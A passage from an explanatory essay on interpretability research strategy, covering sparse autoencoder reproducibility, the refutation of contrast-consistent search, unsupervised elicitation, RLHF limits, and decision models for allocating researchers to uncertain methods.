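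This repair is promising but has limits. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent. The improvement in probing was over other SAEs, so it does not show that a corrected SAE would beat a linear probe on the original activations.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other as closely as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its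 match. On a small Pythia model, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single SAE misses concepts that another run would have found.

The problem was easy to overlook in Gemma Scope because all of its SAEs had started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind.

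More training data helps up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues measured what share of the latents in SAEs trained on less data closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already nearly as good at the smaller sizes. They also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will end up with the same dictionary if training finds the best solution as data increase and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data cannot make the SAEs agree.

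Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this with up to 10 billion tokens. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, though more and more slowly.

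The design of the SAE made a large difference:

| SAE design | Active latents | Variation captured | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets it to zero below that threshold.)

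The oldest design is by far the most stable but reconstructs worst. JumpReLU captured as much variation as the largest TopK setting but had about a third as many unstable latents, so the amount of instability depends partly on the implementation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend more active latents, but among the TopK SAEs in the table, those with more active latents agreed less between seeds. The sweep stopped at 80 active latents, so agreement could still recover nearer to 200.

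The unstable latents also matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off stable latents with switching off four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the stable ones damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, against 11% for stable ones. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic interpretability scores could still be high. Agreement between seeds therefore does distinguish a trained model from a random one.

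Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which do not reappear from one training run to another, mostly occupy the same regions of activation space in each run but divide them up differently. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had their own directions and 20 were crowded into a single plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but any given latent for the crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, so different sets of directions can describe it equally well. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

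*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models represent many concepts as curved shapes instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week lie around a ring. Several different sets of latents can cover a ring equally well, so SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different sets. If this is right, some of the differences between SAEs reflect how models represent concepts, and training alone will not remove them.

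Under certain conditions, a small group of latents can provably represent a whole curved shape. In tests on artificial shapes, SAEs came closest to this at a moderate number of active latents. On Llama, none of the five SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, represented the shapes compactly. They scattered each shape over many partly redundant latents. With calendar years, for example, some latents tracked the decade and others the final digit. The loss rewards only good reconstruction with few active latents, and the scattered version provides that.

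This looks like a fault of the method as people now define it, since it appeared across a wide range of designs and follows from what they have in common. SAEs still have uses. Researchers can group latents that tend to be active together, which Bhalla and colleagues call "a workaround, not a solution". They used such grouping to find a shape nobody had labelled, which represents uncertainty in scientific measurements.

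There is also a workaround for SAEs learning different latents from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Further training made some of its latents less reproducible again, so the loss seems to favour some unstable latents. The method also requires training several SAEs instead of one.

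### Whether a single correct dictionary exists

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines what happens as SAEs get larger. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

One experiment tested whether SAEs are complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE must have been missing information. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 had no similar latent.

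Larger SAEs are less atomic, so training one is not a simple fix for that result. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and will use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination and will use only one for the blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE, even though it contains no new information.

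To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary of the first. It broke 49,152 latents down into combinations of 2,304 simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein became a mixture of science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

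Making an SAE larger adds missing concepts but also produces more combinations. This is good evidence that a bigger dictionary alone will not give the one true list of concepts, but weaker evidence about what other changes could do. The study covered two language models, and the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the dictionary it decomposed. The SAEs, including two for Gemma 2 2B, had about 35 to 44 active latents each, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right number for that model near 200. Having too few active latents encourages mixing, so some of the combinations may come from an adjustable setting. Matryoshka SAEs also seem to reduce the combinations.

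Leask and colleagues are not sure that canonical units exist, and they advise trying several SAE sizes and picking whichever suits the task. If canonical units don't exist, SAEs have failed at something no method could do. That would justify narrowing the claim about SAEs, but it would be a poor reason to replace them with another method meant to find the same units.

### A method refuted by proof

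The SAE evidence is hard to interpret partly because most of it comes from experiments on particular SAEs. Another method faced a much more general objection.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a language model represents as true, even when it writes something false. Human labels would not be enough, since people do not always know the truth. The researchers used the fact that truth is consistent. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false. They expected few other features inside a language model to be consistent in this way.

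Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into such a pair, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and reads the model's activations on both. It first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and of all the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Training makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

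loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. For one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. CCS seemed to detect information that the model's answers did not show.

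Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any property that sorts questions into two groups, whether or not it relates to truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, even though the probe's output depends only on the number of letters.

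A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If the loss is slightly corrected to treat the two directions alike, any trained probe keeps the same score when *p* is replaced with 1 − *p* for both texts in each pair, for any chosen set of questions. One can therefore make the probe give any pattern of answers by choosing which questions to flip.

These theorems refute the argument from consistency no matter how the probe is trained, but CCS could still work. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations, and training might find truth because it is the most prominent feature there. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

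Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to film reviews and tested whether probes could tell which reviews were positive. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly tracked her opinion, though the researchers note that these probes might only have been checking whether the same word appeared twice. In a subtler version, earlier examples showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics. Probes trained on labels worked well throughout.

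CCS also gave much the same answers as principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most, without using consistency. The original results therefore seem to have come mostly from the paired texts, with little contribution from the loss.

People could still try to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changed how the activations are prepared to deal with features more prominent than knowledge. Such a change may make the probe more likely to find truth in a particular dataset. But as long as the loss function stays the same, a low loss is still no evidence that the probe has found truth.

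### The approach after the refutation

Farquhar and colleagues suspected that later methods would have similar trouble. A language model has to represent what many people believe to predict what they write, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. They presented this as speculation, since their theorems covered only CCS.

Others continued with the broader approach of getting knowledge out of models without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a group that included Burns, replaced the probe with a search for a good set of labels. They gave each possible set a score:

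score = α × Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the language model can confidently predict each label *yᵢ* after seeing all the other examples with their labels. This favours labels that follow a single idea the model understands. The second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the labels it produced.

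On mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The results seemed too good to be true, so the researchers removed the labels from their files and reran the method, and one of them repeated the work with separate code. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

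The theorems about CCS do not apply here, because the new score depends on what the language model can predict, and answers based on counting letters would probably score badly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical explanation. Searching for a coherent set of answers amounts to preferring answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, which is the best available guide to what real data look like.

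That explanation also shows where the method should fail. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem points to the sun. It is more worrying when the model has a clear idea but the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every prompting and probing method tested did worse on datasets with prominent features other than truth. Combining several predictors helped but did not solve the problem. Such a failure may go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to reveal it.

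Concluding from the 2023 proof that the whole approach could not work would have been an overcorrection, since a different method soon matched human labels on realistic tasks. But the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated with Banana and Shed persists beyond the method they tested.

### Sorting the problems of RLHF

For most methods there is never a proof either way, so people have to judge which problems are fixable. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) tried to do this systematically in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to get high scores from it. They called a problem tractable if better work within RLHF could deal with it, and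 fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that was no longer RLHF, though better RLHF might still reduce a fundamental problem.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes careless mistakes by the people giving feedback as a tractable problem, and people's inability to judge difficult tasks as a fundamental one. Experiments by Wen and colleagues support treating these differently. In one, the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. Each training example was labelled by one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. Training on the single judgements gave clearly worse results than a method that used no human labels. Collecting more votes per training example is an ordinary improvement to RLHF, and would probably have closed some of that gap.

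Another task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were perfectly consistent in their answers but only 60% accurate, so more careful work would not have helped. The method without labels reached 80%, the same as training on the correct answers. This solution removed the human judgements, as the definition of a fundamental problem requires, but the Claude experiment kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning. A fundamental problem with a method may therefore lie in one replaceable part of it.

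Casper and colleagues also considered it a fundamental problem that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members want different things. Switching from RLHF to one of the newer methods would not solve this problem. The poem experiment showed that a model cannot guess an unusual preference that nobody has told it about, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found that methods without human labels were often overconfident on questions about values. Calling the problem fundamental is therefore not enough to justify the switch.

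## Adding up the evidence and counting the cost of continuing

A team working on a disappointing method usually has a handful of poor results rather than proof either way of whether the method can work. It has to estimate how likely the method still is to succeed, then decide how many people to keep on it. Two teams can agree on the probability and still decide differently, because one values success more or has better uses for its people. The probabilities and values in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates for SAEs or any other real method.

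### Combining several failures

Suppose a team thinks a method is equally likely to be a major advance or a modest tool. A major advance would fail to beat strong baselines on half of the tasks people try, and a modest tool on 90% of them. Each failure then changes the odds that the method is a major advance:

odds after = odds before × *P*(failure if major) / *P*(failure if modest)

The odds start at 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. One failure lowers the probability of a major advance from 50% to 36%. Four failures lower the odds to about 0.095, or a probability of about 9%. A team can therefore change its plans after the fourth failure even if no single result would have led it to do so.

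A success counts for more than a failure in this example because a modest tool rarely succeeds. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one success almost cancels three failures.

The 9% figure assumes that the four failures are independent apart from their shared dependence on the method's quality. If all four studies used the same model and SAEs, a single fault could have caused every failure. If this overlap means the four results provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the probability of a major advance is about 24%.

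### How far the negative studies overlap

When Smith and colleagues explained DeepMind's decision, they cited three negative studies besides their own: one on probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, one on steering by Wu and colleagues, and one on unlearning, which means making a model forget something.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small chat models. They looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that were often active on text related to bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia. They set each one to a large negative value whenever it became active, because setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. They compared this with finetuning the model to distort its activations on hazardous text. Both techniques could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but the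 SAE edits did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The SAE edits seemed to do less damage to predictions of ordinary web text, so counting the study as a plain failure would leave out this possible advantage.

| Study | Task | SAEs tested | Authors from DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, plus versions trained on chats | All |
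| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing on 113 datasets | Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B | Two of five |
| Wu and colleagues | Detecting and steering towards concepts | Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B | None |
| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, and their own SAEs for an older Gemma model | One of three |

All four studies used Gemma Scope, and three had authors from the team that built it. Gemma Scope also had known flaws, some of which Matryoshka training resolves, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

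The overlap is only partial, because the tasks were quite different and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with SAEs that another group had trained. But results could also change with the SAEs. Farrell and colleagues ran a control in which the same latents triggered the edit, but it pushed the activations in a random direction. This made unlearning much worse with Gemma Scope, but not with their own SAEs on the older model.

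The studies overlap largely because SAEs are expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, wrote that the cost of training a full set was limiting research outside industry, and they released theirs so that others could do more ambitious work. The release succeeded, but it also led separate groups to test the same dictionaries. The overlap affects good results too. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained new SAEs, but still on Gemma 2 2B, and evaluated them on 113 probing tasks with Gemma Scope for comparison.

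We can also include the shared fault in the calculation. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Gemma Scope has a fault that would make even a major advance fail each test 90% of the time. A major advance would then fail all four tests with probability 0.75 × 0.5⁴ + 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or 0.21, and a modest tool with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Starting from even odds, four failures would leave a 24% chance that the method is a major advance, the same as two independent failures would.

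More studies of the same SAEs would add little evidence. A fifth failure on Gemma Scope would lower the probability from 24% to 22%, and further failures could never bring it below 20%, because the shared fault could still explain them all. A failure on SAEs without that fault would lower it to 15%. The real studies probably provide less evidence than four independent results but more than one, since they covered several tasks and one of them included a second family of models.

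### Missing failures and selected successes

Researchers who try a method without success often publish nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a downstream task. One was the unlearning study, and the other found that SAE latents were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography. Kantamneni and colleagues also listed three successes, each of which examined a single example in detail. DeepMind's result appeared in a collection of short research notes that the team had not considered suitable for a paper.

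Suppose researchers publish every success but only a third of their failures. Three-quarters of published results will then be successes if the method is a major advance, and a quarter will be if it is a modest tool. A published success multiplies the odds that the method is a major advance by 3 instead of 5, and a published failure divides them by 3 instead of 1.8. So when most failures go unpublished, a published success is weaker evidence for the method, and a published failure is stronger evidence against it. The reverse is true if the method has become so unfashionable that successes are harder to publish than failures.

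Selection can also happen within one project. If a team tries ten tasks and reports only the one that worked, readers may mistake it for a success on a task chosen in advance. But a modest tool that succeeds on 10% of tasks has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A major advance would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the report should multiply the odds that the tool is a major advance by only about 1.5. Kantamneni and colleagues thought that Anthropic's favourable result for SAE probes, which came from one dataset, might be an exception of this kind.

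Unpublished failures matter less to the DeepMind team's main argument, which is that if the method had been a big step forward, good uses of it would have been easier to find. Researchers had strong reasons to publish such uses, so their scarcity is evidence even if nobody knows how many attempts failed. The few successes with clear baselines were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns used to search text).

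But the argument depends on what the studies tested. All four negative studies started with concepts someone had already chosen, while Peng and colleagues think SAEs are mainly good for discovering unknown ones. Suppose a team initially gives SAEs a 50% chance of being a modest tool, a 25% chance of being a major advance at everything, and a 25% chance of being a major advance only at discovery. SAEs that are good only at discovery would fail on known concepts as often as a modest tool would. After four independent failures on known concepts, the chances are 65% for a modest tool, 3% for an advance at everything, and 32% for an advance only at discovery.

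These failures nearly rule out the possibility that SAEs are an advance at everything, but they don't change the relative odds of SAEs being a modest tool or an advance at discovery. This fits the conclusions of the DeepMind team, who were generally pessimistic but excited about using SAEs to explore mysterious failures in models.

### What the tools cost

Continuing with a method can mean building tools, keeping them usable, or paying researchers to improve the method. A team can cut spending on one of these without cutting the others.

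Building SAEs for a whole model is a large project. Gemma Scope's main release contained over 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 including versions with different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues reported using more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind reported in its announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), that the project used about 15% of the computation for training Gemma 2 9B.

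They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for a single token are 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so eight billion tokens take up about 115,000 gigabytes. The team collected activations at three places in every layer. They found that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

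For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, Google DeepMind stored about 110 million gigabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The release covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of its tools read several layers at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a simple version of these tools, doubling the number of layers quadruples both the computation and the number of parameters. The team reduced the computation by using more efficient code and starting from SAEs they had already trained on single layers.

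This came nine months after DeepMind's team had deprioritized SAEs, but the two decisions are compatible because the earlier one was about improving SAEs, not using them. McDougall and colleagues said they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study models, and that they were less excited about research into new SAE designs. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team mentions the earlier deprioritization and hopes the new release will be useful to others.

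Money already spent on Gemma Scope should not affect future decisions. Its SAEs already exist, so a researcher who wants to use them to study Gemma 2 pays very little. Studying a different model usually means paying for new SAEs, so keeping the method available for current models is a recurring cost.

Continuing work on a method also takes effort from people outside the lab developing it. In early 2026, after DeepMind had finished training Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia (2026) was still uploading web pages and automatic descriptions for more than 64 million latents.

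Smith and colleagues suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute. That makes sense if SAEs are a practical tool, because a user may not mind a somewhat worse dictionary, but less sense for someone who hopes to find a model's one true list of concepts.

### How many researchers to keep

Keeping researchers on a method means giving up what they would have achieved on other work. For example, in a team of six working on one method, the first researcher might add 3 percentage points to the chance of success, and each of the next five might add 1. The first adds more because one person can keep the code running, try the most promising idea, and notice if somebody else makes progress. Any of the six would produce 3 units of value on another project.

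| Value of success | Gain from the first researcher | Gain from each of the next five | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 units | 12 | 4 | Keep all six |
| 150 units | 4.5 | 1.5 | Keep one |
| 80 units | 2.4 | 0.8 | Drop the method |

The evidence is the same in every row, because the percentage points don't change. At 400 units, every researcher gains more than the 3 units available elsewhere, so the team should continue. At 150 units, only the first researcher does, so the team should deprioritize the method. At 80 units, even the first researcher would do more good on another project, so the team should stop developing the method. If the existing tools aren't worth using either, the team should drop the method altogether.

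The value of other work matters just as much. If these researchers could produce only 1 unit elsewhere, the team should keep all six at a value of 150. Someone who has spent years learning to train SAEs may be in this position, while a researcher at a large laboratory with several promising projects may not. The two could agree about what the same negative results show and still reasonably make different choices.

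The evidence changes how many percentage points each researcher adds to the chance of success. Suppose only a major advance can succeed. If the method is a major advance, the first researcher adds one chance in eight of success, and each of the next five adds one in 24. With a 24% chance that the method is a major advance, those contributions are the 3 points and 1 point in the example. With a 9% chance, they are about 1.1 points and 0.4 points. At a value of 400, the first researcher then adds about 4.4 units and each of the others about 1.5, so the team should keep only one person.

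In this example, the decision to keep six people or one depends only on whether the four failures count as four independent failures or two. A team that overlooks the overlap between studies would move five people when it should keep all six.

Nobody can measure these percentage points for a real method. The calculation is still useful because it separates disagreements about the chance of success from disagreements about what the researchers could do elsewhere.

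### Learning cheaply before committing

A team can spend resources on gathering more evidence before choosing, and economists call the value of being able to do this option value. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives a simple rule for doing this when there are several uncertain alternatives.

He imagined a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs *c* and reveals a reward *x*. The searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best reward found so far. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price *z*, the guaranteed reward at which the searcher would no longer care whether to open the box. Without delays, it satisfies

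*c* = *E*[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box for someone who already has *z*. The searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

The formula is simpler when a project either succeeds and yields *R*, with probability *p*, or yields nothing. The average gain is then *p*(*R* − *z*), so

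*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*

Suppose a team needs a better detector and has two ideas. Improving probes costs 10 and has an 80% chance of producing a detector worth 50. Improving SAEs costs 12 and has a 10% chance of producing one worth 200. Weitzman's rule is to start with the project that has the higher reservation price, which is 50 − 10/0.8, or 37.5, for probes and 200 − 12/0.1, or 80, for SAEs. The rule therefore puts SAEs first, although most people would start with probes because their expected profit is 30, compared with 8 for SAEs.

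The reason is that even if probes produced a detector worth 50, the SAE project would still be worth trying, so a team that starts with probes always pays for both projects. A team that starts with SAEs has a 10% chance of a detector worth 200, in which case it never pays for the probe project. The expected profit is 34 from starting with probes and 35 from starting with SAEs. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example, in which the searcher would open the riskier box next whatever the safer one contained.

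Weitzman illustrated the point with two technologies that an organization might develop. One was cheaper and faster to develop, had a higher average reward, and was less risky. Developing the other one first was still better, but only slightly, with an expected value of 56.3 compared with 55.9.

The rule favours long shots because only rewards above the reservation price affect it. This fits what happened with SAEs fairly well. Smith and colleagues thought the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that SAEs would be transformative. If negative results cut the chance of success in the example from 10% to 5%, the SAE project's reservation price falls from 80 to −40, and nobody should run it. The early enthusiasm and the later retreat could therefore both have been reasonable. But if a project with a 5% chance of success cost 5 instead of 12, its reservation price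 would be 100, and it would go first again.

### Where the rule fits research badly

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals exactly what it contains. Research projects seldom give such clear results, since a failed project may leave people unsure whether the method or the implementation was at fault. Weitzman named several other features of real research that his model leaves out.

Researchers can pay for a project in stages. Suppose a full project costs 30 and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 200. Its expected profit is −10, so the team should not commit to it. Now add a pilot study that costs 2. Projects that would succeed always pass the pilot, and 20% of the others pass too. The team then pays for the full project only 28% of the time, which lowers its expected cost to 8.4 and raises the expected profit to 20 − 8.4 − 2, or 9.6. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,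 from DeepMind's team, similarly recommends limiting the time for open-ended exploration and then testing the results on a concrete task.

Related methods also tend to succeed or fail together, so a team can learn about the others from a result about one. Smith and colleagues, for example, extended their pessimism to other techniques based on SAEs. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should open a box earlier if it gives information about other boxes, but he found no simple rule for this. Adam (1999) later showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best order for many ways of learning during the search.

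Weitzman's searcher gets nothing until the search ends, while a working probe is useful immediately. He noted that when rewards arrive during the search, starting with a cheap, low-risk project could be best. This supports DeepMind's advice to try the simplest methods first and design new ones only when those have failed. Trying simple methods first also sacrifices very little. If the probe project in the detector example cost 0.5 instead of 10, starting with it would lower the expected profit by only 0.05 and give the team a baseline for judging the SAE project.

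A team with time for only one project should choose probes, which have an expected profit of 30, even though SAEs have the higher reservation price. The rule gives the best order for a team that can keep searching, so it is a poor guide for one with a close deadline.

Finally, people can use a method without testing it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies searchers who may take a closed box without looking inside. They save the cost of inspection but may get less than they expected, and having this option can change both the best order for inspecting boxes and the best time to stop. That may be a reasonable gamble in economics, but it is a much worse one for a developer choosing a safety monitor, because the harm from missing dangerous behaviour may far outweigh the savings from skipping the test.

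For SAEs, an obvious pilot is to repeat the tests from the negative studies on Gemma Scope 2, with new baselines for the Gemma 3 models. The tasks and the trained SAEs already exist. DeepMind trained both the old and new SAEs, so the results would not be fully independent, but the new ones were trained on different models with a technique meant to fix some of the old faults. In the example with a shared fault, a failure on SAEs without that fault would lower the chance of a major advance from 24% to 15%, and a success would raise it to 62%. At a value of 400 units, the failure would be enough to justify reducing the team from six researchers to one.

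## When one team's decision becomes the field's

When a team decides how many people to keep on a method, it usually treats everyone else's work as fixed. That is reasonable for one team, but if every other team copies its decision, nobody is left doing the work the first team was counting on.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind guessed that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but they did not recommend that everyone stop working on them. The right share of effort could be smaller than it was in early 2025 and still be well above zero. The team wrote that they would be excited to see anyone with a promising way to fix a fault in SAEs pursue it.

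### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of the same molecule. Each chemist has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with guesswork and toy models, so they all use X-rays. But only guesswork could have worked, so nobody finds the structure, although every chemist chose sensibly.

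In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success depends on the number of people *n* working on it:

chance = *p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here *p* is the highest chance the method could reach with unlimited people, and *k* is how quickly its chance rises as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumed that at most one of the methods can work, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

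Suppose a field has 20 researchers, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 60% for method A and 10% for method B.

| People on A | People on B | Chance from A | Chance from B | Field's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| 14 | 6 | 56% | 7% | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 52% | 9% | 61% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The best split has six people on B, even though A is six times as promising, because the twentieth person on A adds only a quarter of a percentage point, while the first person on B adds 1.8 points. If the field starts with ten people on each method, it is over-invested in B, and moving four people to A raises the chance from 61% to 63%. But moving all ten lowers it from 61% to 59%.

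Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on A, in a field of *N* people, is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*ᴬ − ln *p*ᴮ) / 2*k*

For a field of 20 people, this puts about 14.5 on A. For a field of five it gives 7, which is more people than there are, so all five should work on A. A team of five that ignores everyone else will therefore choose A, and if four such teams do this, nobody works on B. A team that looks at what the others are doing may choose differently, because with three teams already on A, the fourth would add 1.9 points by joining them and 6.3 by working on B.

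The case for splitting is weaker if both methods can succeed at the same job. If their successes are independent and one is enough, the best split is 17 and 3, which raises the field's chance of success by only one percentage point over putting everyone on A. The table still applies if the methods do different jobs of equal value, because success with one doesn't make the other redundant. So the argument for keeping people on SAEs is stronger if SAEs can discover unknown concepts than if they are only another way to build detectors.

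Kitcher thought ambition could produce a good split without anyone planning it. Suppose researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it. They then have a reason to avoid a crowded method. If *p* were 50% for A and 30% for B, they would settle at 14 on A and 6 on B. The field's chance of success would be 68%, compared with about 70% for the best split and 49% with everyone on A. With the original 60% and 10%, though, ambition isn't enough to produce a split. When everyone works on A, each person has a 2.9% chance of the prize, and anyone who moved to B alone would have only 1.8%.

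Some methods also need a critical mass of people. In another version of the model, if ten people can realize a method's full promise, five people realize half of it but one person realizes less than 3%. Nobody gains much by moving alone, so Kitcher saw an advantage in laboratory directors who can move several people at once. But a director can also do harm by moving a whole team away and leaving a method with too few people. This could happen more easily to SAE training, which is expensive, than to research that uses already released SAEs.

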